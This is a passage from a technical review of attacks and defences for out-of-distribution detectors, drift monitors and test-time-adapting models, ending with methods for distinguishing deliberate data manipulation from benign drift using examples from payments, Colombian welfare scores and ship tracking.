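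However, ROSS's results against the strongest attack are only slightly better than guessing. When it accepted 95% of familiar images, fDBD with ROSS also accepted 82% of the unfamiliar images that the attack disguised. Most of these attacks targeted the original score, not ROSS. The researchers also tried an attack aimed at ROSS itself, using five noisy copies and changes of up to 4 levels, and found it weaker than the standard one.

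More noise gives more protection, up to a point, but makes the detector worse on ordinary images. With GEN, a score based on the model's probabilities, the AUROC on ordinary images was 0.91 with low noise and 0.85 with the researchers' recommended setting. Against disguised images with changes of up to 8 levels, it was 0.19 and 0.54, respectively. Even more noise lowered the AUROC on ordinary images to 0.59 without improving protection.

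The method needs no retraining. On a graphics processor that handles the copies in parallel, it took 11.4 milliseconds per image instead of 9.6. It offers no mathematical guarantee that the detector will withstand all changes below a given size.

### Training on attacked examples

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, change the network instead of the score. Their method, SaGD, trains the network on images altered by the Jitter attack, which adds noise to the attacker's objective and reduces changes that are larger than necessary. The network learns to group images of the same class in two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space. Training also favours parameters that can change slightly without greatly increasing the network's error. The detector then scores inputs by nearest-neighbour distance.

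The researchers used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other image sets as unfamiliar data. They averaged results over clean images and five attacks with changes of up to 8 levels. SaGD had an AUROC of 0.948 and an FPR95 of 28%, compared with 0.874 and 43% for ATD, the best earlier defence they tested. On clean images, SaGD's AUROC was 0.958, slightly below the 0.961 of the same network without this training.

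These results depend heavily on the training attack. When the researchers trained with PGD instead of Jitter, the average AUROC fell to 0.717, and even on clean images it was only 0.603. Doubling the size of the changes in the PGD test roughly doubled SaGD's FPR95. SaGD also requires full retraining for 500 passes through the data and gives no guarantee against untested attacks.

SaGD's 0.948 is not evidence that it is better than ROSS, whose best result at 8 levels was 0.59, because the attacks differed. Li and colleagues used attacks designed to make classifiers give wrong answers, whereas Stoica and colleagues directly attacked the familiarity score. An attack that fools a classifier may change a nearest-neighbour distance only incidentally.

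Adversarial training can also weaken detectors when there is no attack. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on the million-image ImageNet collection but with different methods. As one kind of adversarial training became stronger, accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, and the reported AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.89 to 0.74.

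Detection improved as network accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and declined slightly at higher accuracies. Some training techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, also make familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce more similar outputs. No detector was best for every network. The match between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone.

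MSP distinguished correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but its AUROC for misclassified familiar images was only 0.677. For the nearest-neighbour distance, the figures were 0.891 and 0.840. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks with unusual training. Their results also mean that an operator who retrains a model should test the detector again, even if the new model is more accurate.

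### Should a detector flag a slightly altered familiar input?

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a photograph of a cat altered to make the classifier label it a dog. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) argue that detectors should catch such images because the images threaten the deployed classifier. They rated only two of the 16 detectors they reviewed as even partly robust, both based on the Mahalanobis distance. Li and colleagues argue that the altered image still shows a cat, so flagging it as unfamiliar causes unnecessary alarms. They want detectors to distinguish it from images of things the model never learned.

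A detector that is excellent by one definition can therefore be useless by the other. For example, a detector that flags every altered image and no others would have an AUROC of 1 in Kalita and Singh's test, which compares clean images with attacked ones. If an attacker altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, as in some of the other studies, the same detector would flag everything and have an AUROC of 0.5.

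It is more useful for an operator to know whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong than whether the image counts as out-of-distribution. If the classifier mislabels the altered cat, the system should not act on the answer. If the classifier still labels it a cat, flagging the image only adds to the queue, which may be what the attacker wants. Kalita and Singh also tested how well scores separate right from wrong answers, using a mixture of clean images and images with changes of up to 2 levels. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for MSP.

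### What is known about tables

There is much less evidence for tabular data such as payments, loans and medical records. *TabularBench* (2024) noted that researchers had not yet thoroughly studied evasion attacks on tabular data, let alone attacks on detectors for it. The image results don't transfer directly, because a limit of 8 brightness levels or a two-degree rotation has no equivalent in records that mix countries, counts and yes-or-no answers.

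Smoothing also needs changes before it can work on tabular data. Noise would turn a yes-or-no feature into a meaningless fraction. With a decision tree, all 25 noisy copies of a payment could fall between the same thresholds and get the same score. σ would then be 0, and ROSS's formula would divide by zero.

*TabAttackBench* (2025) offers indirect evidence by measuring how often attacks on tabular models produce outliers relative to the original data. Attacks that limit the largest change to any single feature consistently produced rows far from that data, while attacks that limit the overall size of the change tended to stay closer. An attacker who expects a detector would probably prefer the second kind.

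The difference depended on the dataset. On breast cancer data, even two of the less conspicuous attacks produced outliers in 67 to 93% of cases. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, one of these attacks produced them in 20 to 79% of cases, depending on the model. These attacks were designed to fool the classifier, not to avoid producing outliers, so the rates probably overstate how many rows a detector would catch once attackers knew about it.

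## Attacks on drift monitors and on models that keep updating

An OOD detector checks one input at a time, so it can accept a thousand payments that each look ordinary even though together they show that fraud has changed. A drift monitor instead compares a recent window of data, such as yesterday's payments, with a reference window, such as the training data, and raises an alert if the two differ by more than a set amount. The operator may then retrain the model, and some systems update themselves without waiting for an alert. An attacker can try to hide a change from the monitor or to influence the update.

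### The population stability index

Many operators measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). The monitor sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up, over all bins:

PSI = Σ (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share / reference share)

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable. Suppose the number of failed payments was missing for 2% of payments in the reference window and is now missing for 5%. With one bin for missing values and one for all others, the PSI is:

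(0.05 − 0.02) × ln(0.05 / 0.02) + (0.95 − 0.98) × ln(0.95 / 0.98) ≈ 0.027 + 0.001 ≈ 0.03

The monitor raises no alert, and wouldn't until about 8.6% of payments lacked the number. For a merchant with 20,000 payments a day, the rise from 2% to 5% means 600 more payments a day without the number, all of which could be fraudulent. Random variation in the daily missing rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise. A low PSI means most of the distribution has stayed the same, so it doesn't rule out an attack in the part that changed. A separate alert on the missing rate, set at 3% for example, would catch the rise.

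The PSI is even lower if the software replaces blanks with 0 before they reach the monitor. If real and filled-in zeros together rise from 80% to 83% of payments, the PSI is 0.006. A monitor that checks each feature separately can also miss changes in the relationships between features. If the missing rate stays at 2% but the blanks move from familiar devices to new ones, the PSI of each feature is 0.

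### Changes that no distance measure can detect

A better distance measure can fix some of these problems, but not those caused by the choice of windows. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that some changing streams escape a monitor whatever distance it uses. Let P and Q be two different distributions, for instance of fraudulent and ordinary payments, and let f(t) be the share of the stream that comes from P at time t:

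distribution at time t = f(t) × P + (1 − f(t)) × Q

The monitor misses the change if, for every pair of windows W₁ and W₂ that it compares:

average of f over W₁ = average of f over W₂

Both windows then contain the same mixture of P and Q, so any distance between them is zero. Conversely, given unlimited data and a distance that is zero only for identical distributions, a monitor misses a change only if the probability of every possible set of inputs balances in this way.

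Suppose a monitor always compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before them. Fraudsters send 240 payments between 2 and 3 o'clock every night, when the merchant normally receives 300. Fraud jumps to 44% of payments in that hour from zero during the rest of the day, but every 24-hour window contains exactly 240 frauds. If the boundary between the windows falls at 2:30, for example, each window contains the second half of one night's attack and the first half of the next. In an endless stream, two such sliding windows miss only patterns that repeat once per window length. Patterns with steadily growing swings could also balance out, but they can't continue forever because a share can't exceed 100%.

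The first night of the attack is different because the monitor compares a day with 240 frauds to a day with none. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that already existed when monitoring began, or one that grows slowly enough to keep each day's increase below the alert level.

Other reference windows have different blind spots.

| Reference window | Changes the monitor misses |
|---|---|
| The period just before the recent window, equally long | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
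| A fixed initial period | Any later pattern that repeats once per length of the recent window and has the same average as the initial period |
| Everything before the recent window | Any change within the initial period, if the stream then stays constant at that period's average |

Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 data points, with a recent window of 100 points. On a repeating stream, the smallest p-value from two sliding windows was usually between 0.27 and 0.39, too high to raise an alert. A fixed reference of 100 points also missed the pattern, but one of 150 points gave p-values of practically zero because it covered one and a half repetitions and so had a different average.

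Operators can catch drift that a single monitor misses by combining monitors, since a combination misses only what all of its parts miss. A monitor that compares two sliding windows misses only repeating patterns, and one with a growing reference window misses only streams that become constant after the initial period. A stream that meets both conditions never changes, so in theory this pair detects every drift. Combining sliding windows of two lengths is less reliable, because monitors with 24-hour and 25-hour windows both miss a pattern that repeats every hour. Block-based detectors avoid this problem by checking for any change within a single window instead of comparing two averages.

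Some operators want their drift monitor to ignore regular cycles, which creates a blind spot. Demand for drinking water follows daily and weekly cycles, and Hinder and colleagues found that monitoring with one-day windows flagged weekends, while one-week windows mainly flagged an actual leak. A merchant might use one-week windows to avoid an alert every Saturday, but the monitor would then also miss fraud that follows a weekly schedule.

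### Watching the cases near the decision boundary

Many changes in the data don't affect a model's decisions, so a monitor that reacts to all of them wastes its operator's time. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe their earlier method MD3, which tracks the margin density:

margin density = cases in the model's uncertain region / all cases

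MD3 detects drift by tracking the share of inputs that fall in a model's uncertain region. For a classifier with an explicit boundary, this region is a band on either side of the boundary. For decision trees, MD3 trains several models on different subsets of the features and counts the cases on which they strongly disagree. If the share of a merchant's payments in the uncertain region rises from its usual 3% to 8%, the model probably no longer fits the traffic. MD3 needs no labels, which helps a merchant that waits weeks for cardholders to dispute charges. In earlier tests, it performed about as well as a method that had every label and raised fewer false alarms than a monitor of the feature distribution.

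An attacker can avoid the uncertain region. Sethi and Kantardzic describe an attack that starts from one input the model accepts, submits variations of it to find others, and blends the accepted ones into many new inputs. If the blends lie well inside the accepted region, the margin density doesn't rise. It may fall, because the blends add to the total number of inputs but not to the number in the margin.

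The proposed remedy, Predict-Detect, prepares for attacks when the operator builds the classifier. Developers usually give a classifier every informative feature to make evasion difficult. But someone who evades such a classifier has to imitate legitimate users in every respect, and retraining on the same features then can't separate the two groups. Predict-Detect accepts slightly easier evasion to keep attacks detectable. For example, a merchant could leave device data out of its blocking model and check whether approved payments increasingly come from new devices. On simulated attacks, Predict-Detect found drifts that conventional detectors with few labels missed, and it needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

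### Models that adapt to every batch

Some models adapt to new data within seconds, without labels. Researchers developed this approach, test-time adaptation, mainly for image recognition, where fog or a new camera can alter every picture. A typical method works as follows:

1. The system collects a batch of inputs, such as 200 images.
2. For each internal feature z of the network, it calculates the batch's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replaces z with (z − μ) / σ. An ordinary network uses the μ and σ from its training data.
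3. Many methods also adjust a few of the network's parameters to make it more confident about the batch. A method called TENT does this by reducing the entropy, −Σ p × log p, which is lowest when one answer gets all the probability.
4. The network classifies the batch and keeps the adjusted parameters for the next one.

Step 2 makes every prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose an internal feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of 200 images, and equals 6 for one of them. The network normalises that value to (6 − 5) / 1 = 1. An attacker then replaces 10 of the other images with ones for which the feature equals 45. The mean rises to 7 and the standard deviation to 8.8, so the first image's feature becomes (6 − 7) / 8.8 = −0.11. A ReLU unit, which outputs 0 for negative inputs, now outputs 0 instead of 1. A payment model has a similar weakness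 if it compares each order with the average of recent orders.

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) searched for malicious images that would make the network give one chosen, unaltered image a particular wrong label. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur or fog, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded in 92.8 to 99.5% of attempts, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains smaller images in ten classes, the same 5% share succeeded in only 23 to 26% of attempts, and the attacker needed 40 images to succeed at least 83% of the time.

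These attackers had large advantages because they knew the network's current parameters, saw every other image in the batch and could change their own images without limit. When Wu and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 8 brightness levels out of 255, the attacker needed 32 malicious images to succeed almost every time on ImageNet-C.

### Attackers who can't see the model or the batch

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker much less information. The attacker knew the adaptation method and had data similar to the training data, but never saw the model, its outputs or other people's inputs. One target updated itself after every image by training on a side task, predicting how far the image had been rotated. The researchers used a substitute model to design images that would make the target fail at this task.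 Ten of them lowered its accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%, but when poisoned images made up a tenth of the stream, accuracy fell by only about 6 points. Another adaptation method, DUA, was vulnerable to images with only random noise added, which an attacker can produce without a substitute model.

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies overstated the danger. Their attacker knows the published starting model but not its later updates, can't see other users' inputs, and has to mix poisoned images into the normal stream. The table shows the percentage of other users' CIFAR-10-C images that the model misclassified. Without adaptation, it misclassified 43.8%.

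| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack under these limits | Su and colleagues' more damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 |

Su and colleagues' conclusion that adaptation methods are more robust than previously believed holds only for some methods. Under the new attacks, TENT was much worse than not adapting at all, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all of their benefit. Both use a running average of the model's parameters, so a single bad batch has little influence. Even without an attacker, TENT raised the error rate on CIFAR-100-C from 46% to 60%.

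### An attack that affects only marked inputs

An attack that raises everybody's error rate may be noticed. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes an attack that redirects predictions only for inputs carrying a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern. The attacker might stick the patch on an object that someone else's camera will photograph, then send specially prepared images to the service so that they enter the same batch as the photo. The result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker does not alter the training data.

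The attacker prepares the images by simulating many batches on the public starting model, aiming both to give marked images the target label and to leave predictions for all other images unchanged. These aims conflicted in 99.9% of the optimisation steps, and simply adding them together reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C to 38%. Keeping each step close to the direction that most improved the attack, and letting the second aim adjust it only within limits, raised the rate to 91%.

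Across three datasets, five adaptation methods and two triggers, the attack succeeded 67 to 97% of the time. Without the attacker's images, marked images received the target label less than 4% of the time. The overall mix of labels barely changed, so a monitor that only tracked how often the model gave each label would probably miss the attack. The attack did disturb the model's confidence and its consistency on altered copies of an image. It disturbed them more than one of two earlier attacks did, although that earlier attack succeeded much less often.

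### Poisoning a model while real drift is under way

Payment models usually learn from labelled cases instead of adapting to each batch. Many streaming systems have two alert levels. At the warning level, they start collecting recent cases, and at the drift level, they replace the old model with one trained on those cases. Anyone who can add cases during the warning period can therefore influence the new model.

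*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) divides poisoning attacks into two types. Instance-based attacks insert individual corrupted cases, with wrong labels or altered features. They don't trigger a false drift alert, but they can make the model adapt too slowly to a real change or overreact to it. Concept-based attacks insert many cases that together form a plausible new pattern. They can trigger false alerts, send adaptation in the wrong direction or stop it. Outlier filters miss these cases because they are consistent with one another.

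For example, suppose fraudsters start buying old accounts, and the merchant's recent data contain 1,000 payments from such accounts, 300 of them fraudulent. The new model should learn a fraud rate of 30%. If the fraudsters add 1,000 small, genuine payments from old accounts, the rate falls to 15%, and the model adapts only halfway. These payments are real and correctly labelled, so, as with poisoning by deletion, there is no false value to find. To make the model overreact, the fraudsters could instead make 200 genuine payments and dispute them all. The rate would rise to 500 in 1,200, or 42%, and the merchant would turn away more honest customers with old accounts.

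A false pattern can also do damage when there is no real change, by making the system retrain unnecessarily and filling the time of the experts who label data with unfamiliar cases. The merchant pays for this labelling even if the experts recognise every malicious case.

Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector that learns to compress and reconstruct recent data, and raises an alert when its reconstructions steadily get worse. Its training method limits the influence of corrupted cases. They report that it resisted poisoning well, whether many or few of the cases were labeled. But the detector assumes that malicious cases are usually a small part of the stream, and in the example above the fraudsters supplied half of the payments from old accounts.

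### How quickly should a model update?

A model that updates quickly makes fewer mistakes after a real change, but it also gives recent inputs more influence. The rule that DUA uses to update its means shows the trade-off:

new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × mean of the latest data

In Cong and colleagues' experiments, α started at about 0.1 and fell towards 0.005. If the true mean suddenly changes, the model's estimate covers half of the difference in 7 updates with α = 0.1, but needs 139 with α = 0.005. However, one malicious update moves the estimate 10% of the way to the attacker's value with α = 0.1, and only 0.5% of the way with α = 0.005.

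Slow updates protect less well against a patient attacker. If 5% of the data in every update is malicious, the mean eventually moves 5% of the way to the attacker's value, whatever α is. Slow updates give the operator more time to notice the attack, but the final damage is the same unless someone removes the malicious data or limits how much any one source can contribute.

Fast retraining, such as every night, could also teach a merchant's model that a new kind of fraud is safe, because the newest frauds enter the training data as honest payments before anyone has disputed them. Waiting for the disputes gives better labels but leaves the old model in use for longer.

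### Defences and what they cost

Wu and colleagues reduced the attacker's influence by mixing statistics from the training data with those from the batch:

mean used = τ × training mean + (1 − τ) × batch mean

They did the same for the variance. In the example with the internal feature, τ = 0.6 gives a mean of 5.8 instead of 7, so the untouched image's value of 6 stays above average. On ImageNet-C, this setting had little effect on accuracy. Combined with a network trained on attacked images, it reduced the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images from 100% to about 20%. Relying entirely on training statistics would remove this weakness, but also the benefit of adapting to the batch.

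Training a network on attacked images can lower its accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that networks trained this way still worked well on distorted photographs once the networks adapted to the batch. But in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) tested such a network without adaptation on unattacked images from PACS, a collection of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. It was right about 58% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

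*MedBN* (2024) replaces the batch mean with the median, which a few extreme values can hardly move. In the same example, the median would rise only from 5 to about 5.07. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their malicious images for a network that uses means, but about 80% of their attacks still succeeded against MedBN. Discarding uncertain inputs before updating failed too, because the model was more certain about the malicious images than about ordinary ones. CoTTA's running average reduced the success rate to about 13%, but blurring, cropping or flipping the malicious images raised it to 41%. CoTTA can therefore be vulnerable to selective attacks even though it did well against attacks on overall accuracy.

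Koziak and Guo's own defence, SAFER, makes four altered copies of each image, for instance by blurring it or adding noise. It compares the network's internal features for the original and the copies, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and gives more weight to those that agree most. The model then adapts to the combined prediction. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels but had to design the changes using a substitute model. The table shows the percentage of PACS images that the model classified correctly.

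| Method | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 85.4 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
| TENT with JPEG compression | 84.6 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| TENT with SAFER, equal weights | 84.3 | 80.4 | 76.8 |
| TENT with SAFER | 84.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

SAFER lowered accuracy on unattacked images by less than one point here, but by about five points on two of the four groups of images in another collection, OfficeHome. Computing time grows with the number of copies, but two copies provide most of the protection and require about three times the original computation. Ordinary JPEG compression achieves most of the improvement with a single version of each image, so an operator with limited computing power might start with that. SAFER's protection collapsed when the attacker took its random alterations into account.

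An operator can also prevent one user's inputs from influencing another's predictions by using a method that adapts to each input separately. This avoids the attacks on shared batches, but Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse than those that use a whole batch.

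## How to tell benign drift from deliberate manipulation

A drift alert shows that the data changed, but not why. In the earlier example, the share of payments with no failed-payment count rose from 2% to 5%. A bug in a new version of the merchant's app could cause this, and so could fraudsters who have learned to hide the count. If the affected payments look the same in both cases, no test on the inputs can distinguish the two causes.

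*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) points out that detectors that track a model's errors treat every alarm as a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, while detectors that compare inputs can report only a change in P(x). Oda's monitor measures both and reports which one changed. This helps an operator decide whether to retrain, but it doesn't show whether the change was deliberate. When fraudsters start hiding a value, blanks become both more common and riskier, so P(x) and P(y | x) both change. A bug that leaves the value blank in an app popular with fraudsters has the same effect.

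*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies drift by its causal origin and shows on simulated data that different origins leave different patterns. These patterns can help locate a change, but they may not distinguish a bug from fraud, since both can affect the same part of the system.

### What counts as manipulation

A change in the data is manipulation if people make it because of the model's decisions and benefit from it. An operator can check this by asking whether the change would have happened if the model had ignored the feature. The bug would still have erased the failed-payment counts, but the fraudsters would have had no reason to hide them.

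Sethi and Kantardzic similarly define adversarial drift as drift that affects only malicious cases, depends on the deployed classifier and is intended to defeat it. Manipulation should therefore appear mainly in features that influence the score, and in the direction that helps the sender, whereas a bug also erases values that would have helped the sender.

The definition needs an exception for people who respond to a model by improving. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement, which changes the true outcome for the better, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. A borrower who pays off a debt to get a better credit score may also become less likely to default, while one who hides the debt gets the better score but remains just as risky.

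### How much one missing value proves

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a case with a missing value is an attack:

P(attack | missing) = P(missing | attack) × P(attack) / P(missing)

Suppose 1% of payments are attacks, and a value is missing from 60% of attacks and 2% of legitimate payments. An outage then raises the rate for legitimate payments to 30%. The table shows the effect on 100,000 payments.

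| | Attacks with the value missing | Honest payments with the value missing | Chance that a missing value means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 600 | 1,980 | 23% |
| During the outage | 600 | 29,700 | 2% |

The outage makes attacks harder to detect, even if the attackers did nothing to cause it. With the costs in the earlier example of payments without a score, blocking was cheapest when the chance of an attack was above about 15%, so the merchant would block payments with the missing value on a normal day but only ask for more evidence during the outage. Even if every attacker hid the value, a payment missing it during the outage would have only a 3% chance of being an attack.

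The merchant can remove much of this cover by recording why each value is missing. If the log identifies the values that the outage erased, a gap that the outage didn't cause still means a chance of about 23%.

Further evidence can also raise the probability again. It is easiest to combine evidence using odds:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | honest)

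During the outage, the missing value changes the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 2:99. If the payment also comes from a type of device that is ten times as common in attacks as in honest payments, the odds rise to 20:99, a probability of 17%. This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among attacks and among honest payments. Blocking one script can hide both the device and the browser, so those two missing values may be a single piece of evidence.

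### When the change began and whose data it affects

Timing is often the quickest clue. If the rate of missing values jumps five minutes after the merchant releases a new version of its app, and only in that version, the likely cause is a bug, and restoring the old version should bring the values back. But fraudsters may discover the bug and start exploiting it, so an accidental change can turn into manipulation. A sudden failure can also look like an attack, as one first did to Cloudflare's engineers in November 2025.

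Another clue is how widely the change is spread. A bug usually affects everyone who uses the faulty software, while manipulation may be concentrated in a few accounts, devices or suppliers. But many innocent gaps can also come from a single source, as when a company's firewall blocks the merchant's script, and fraudsters can spread their payments over hundreds of accounts.

Sources can also differ because they serve different people. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, study this problem using US health insurers, which receive more government money if they report more diagnoses. In their model, an insurer whose customers have a true diagnosis rate of d\* reports the rate d that maximises:

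R(d) − λ × c(d − d\*)

R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures the insurer's reluctance to exaggerate. Chang and colleagues proved that the reported rate gives only a lower bound on λ, because the government doesn't know d\*.

In their example, R(d) = d and c(x) = x². The first insurer has healthy customers, with a true diagnosis rate of 5%, and λ = 10. It reports 10%, so half of its diagnoses are false. The second has sicker customers, with a true rate of 12%, and λ = 30. It reports 13.7%, so about an eighth of its diagnoses are false. An auditor who looked only at the reported rates would investigate the second insurer. The lower limits for λ, 5 and 3.7, would also wrongly suggest that the second insurer is more willing to exaggerate.

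Chang and colleagues instead estimate what each insurer would have reported for the other's customers. This gives the correct ranking if the records include everything that affects both the choice of insurer and the diagnoses, and if exaggeration explains all remaining differences. They tested the approach on simulated data with 20 agents, their term for parties that might cheat. When the agents served very different populations, auditing the seven most suspicious caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a detector that looks for outliers. When the populations were alike, the outlier detector did about as well.

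They also ranked US states by how much doctors and hospitals seemed to exaggerate diabetes diagnoses in Medicare, the public insurance for older people. States with more for-profit providers tended to rank higher, as the researchers expected, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Nobody knows the true ranking, and differences in the quality of care could also explain the results.

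### Crowding at a threshold

Manipulation can leave a clearer trace when people know the threshold for a decision. If a merchant reviews all orders above $500, fraudsters who know this will place orders just below $500. One order for $495 isn't suspicious, but many more orders for $495 than for $505 may be.

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people and found this pattern in a Colombian poverty score. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed households, and a formula turned their answers into a score from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the least poor. Urban families with scores of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits.

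The central government gave local officials the formula some time after July 1997. In 1998 a sharp drop in the number of people appeared exactly at the threshold, with many more scoring just below it than just above. The drop grew in the following years.

Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the drop. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47, so the formula could not have produced it. A recession in 1999 made people poorer, but this would not explain a break at one score. They also applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no incentive to manipulate the answers, and found a smooth distribution of scores. The mix of neighbourhoods that municipalities visited changed little, so they had not started to concentrate on poorer ones.

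Other evidence suggested that officials were involved. About 415,000 people had answers almost identical to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker.

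Politicians also had a motive, since benefits could win votes. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 was larger in municipalities with close races. The researchers found no such relationship in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. They roughly estimate that three million people received lower scores than they should have.

Crowding has innocent causes too. Many shops charge $499 for a product, so a merchant should compare orders around $500 with those from before the review rule. Crowding also doesn't show which individuals are responsible, because some families with a score of 46 really were that poor. And it is unlikely to appear if nobody outside knows the threshold or how to reach it. Colombia, for example, kept the formula secret when it introduced a new questionnaire in 2003.

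The household surveys were useful because the people who manipulated the scores had no reason to manipulate the surveys. A second source can still mislead if it covers different people or asks different questions. Camacho and Conover therefore used survey data only from similar neighbourhoods, and relied partly on the 1993 survey because its questions were almost identical to those used for the score.

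### Later outcomes and changes to the rule

Outcomes can show whether payments with missing values are riskier. If cardholders dispute 30% of payments with no failed-payment count but only 1% of the others, the merchant should treat a missing count as a sign of risk. However, disputes take weeks to arrive, and the merchant never learns what would have happened with payments it blocked. A high dispute rate also doesn't prove that anyone hid the count deliberately, since a bug that drops the count in an app popular with fraudsters would have the same effect.

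The most direct test of manipulation is to change the rule and see whether behaviour changes. Suppose the merchant starts requiring extra authentication for payments where the count is missing, but only for a random half of existing accounts. A bug would erase counts at the same rate in both groups. If the missing rate falls to 2.5% in the group with the check but stays at 5% in the other, some people were hiding the count because of how the model used it.

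Honest people may also respond, for instance by filling in an optional field to avoid an extra step. The experiment therefore shows that incentives affect the gaps, but not that the people responding are fraudsters. It can also miss manipulation if fraudsters don't notice the new rule or switch to accounts in the other group. Colombia's release of its formula resembled such an experiment, but it applied to the whole country at once, so the researchers had to rule out other causes separately.

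### Ships that stop transmitting

Ship tracking shows how an analyst can separate deliberate gaps in data from accidental ones without knowing what anyone intended. Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), which regularly broadcasts their identity, position and speed to prevent collisions. Researchers also use these signals to monitor fishing. Crews can switch off the transmitter, but signals can disappear by accident in crowded waters, when few satellites are overhead, and when ships sail beyond the range of receivers on land.

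Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, examined more than 3.7 billion messages sent by fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. They first excluded gaps that poor reception could easily explain. The remaining gaps met three conditions:

- They lasted at least 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much over shorter periods.
- They occurred more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded coastal waters and the point where satellites take over from land receivers.
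- They occurred where satellites normally received more than ten positions per vessel per day.

The researchers then counted how many positions satellites had received from the same ship in the 12 hours before each gap. They classified a gap as suspected deliberate disabling if there were at least 14. When a ship's strong signal suddenly stops in an area with good reception, the crew has probably switched off the transmitter.

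The researchers chose this rule by comparing several versions against a labelled set of deliberate shutdowns from exactEarth, a company whose satellite data they had not used to find the gaps. They preferred missing some shutdowns to wrongly accusing crews, so they selected the rule by its F0.5 score, which gives false alarms more weight than missed cases. On this test set, 86% of the gaps that the rule flagged were deliberate, and it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. Its F0.5 score of 0.739 implies that it found a little under half of the deliberate gaps.

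By Bayes' rule, if only one gap in ten were deliberate and the error rates stayed the same, just under 60% of flagged gaps would be deliberate, instead of 86%. Flags could therefore be less reliable in regions where deliberate gaps are rarer than in the test set.

The researchers found 55,368 suspected shutdowns, which hid between 3.2% and 6% of fishing vessels' activity in the waters they studied. The lower figure limits each gap to two weeks, and the higher one, more than 4.9 million hours, includes every gap in full.

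Welch and colleagues used fixed rules to separate the deliberate gaps from the technical ones. A neural network had first identified fishing activity and gear types from the messages, but they applied machine learning to the suspected shutdowns only to study motives. They trained boosted regression trees to distinguish places where crews switched off from places where they fished without switching off. Shutdowns were more common where refrigerated cargo ships waited, possibly to take on fish at sea, and near the edges of other countries' waters. The *Oyang 77* switched off nine times near Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and authorities charged it with fishing there illegally.

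Other motives were harmless. Tuna vessels often switched off AIS near areas with pirate attacks, and trawlers did so in rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the grounds from competitors. Many of the shutdowns off Alaska were by US trawlers that the authorities could still track through a separate system. Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern* explains that switching off AIS is generally legal in itself and that international rules exempt most fishing vessels from carrying it.

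### Ship tracking since 2022

Later work shows that the proportion of deliberate gaps varies considerably. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) found that gaps hid 6 to 19% of fishing activity in that region, but deliberate shutdowns accounted for only 11 to 16% of the hidden activity. Technical problems such as poor satellite coverage accounted for most of it.

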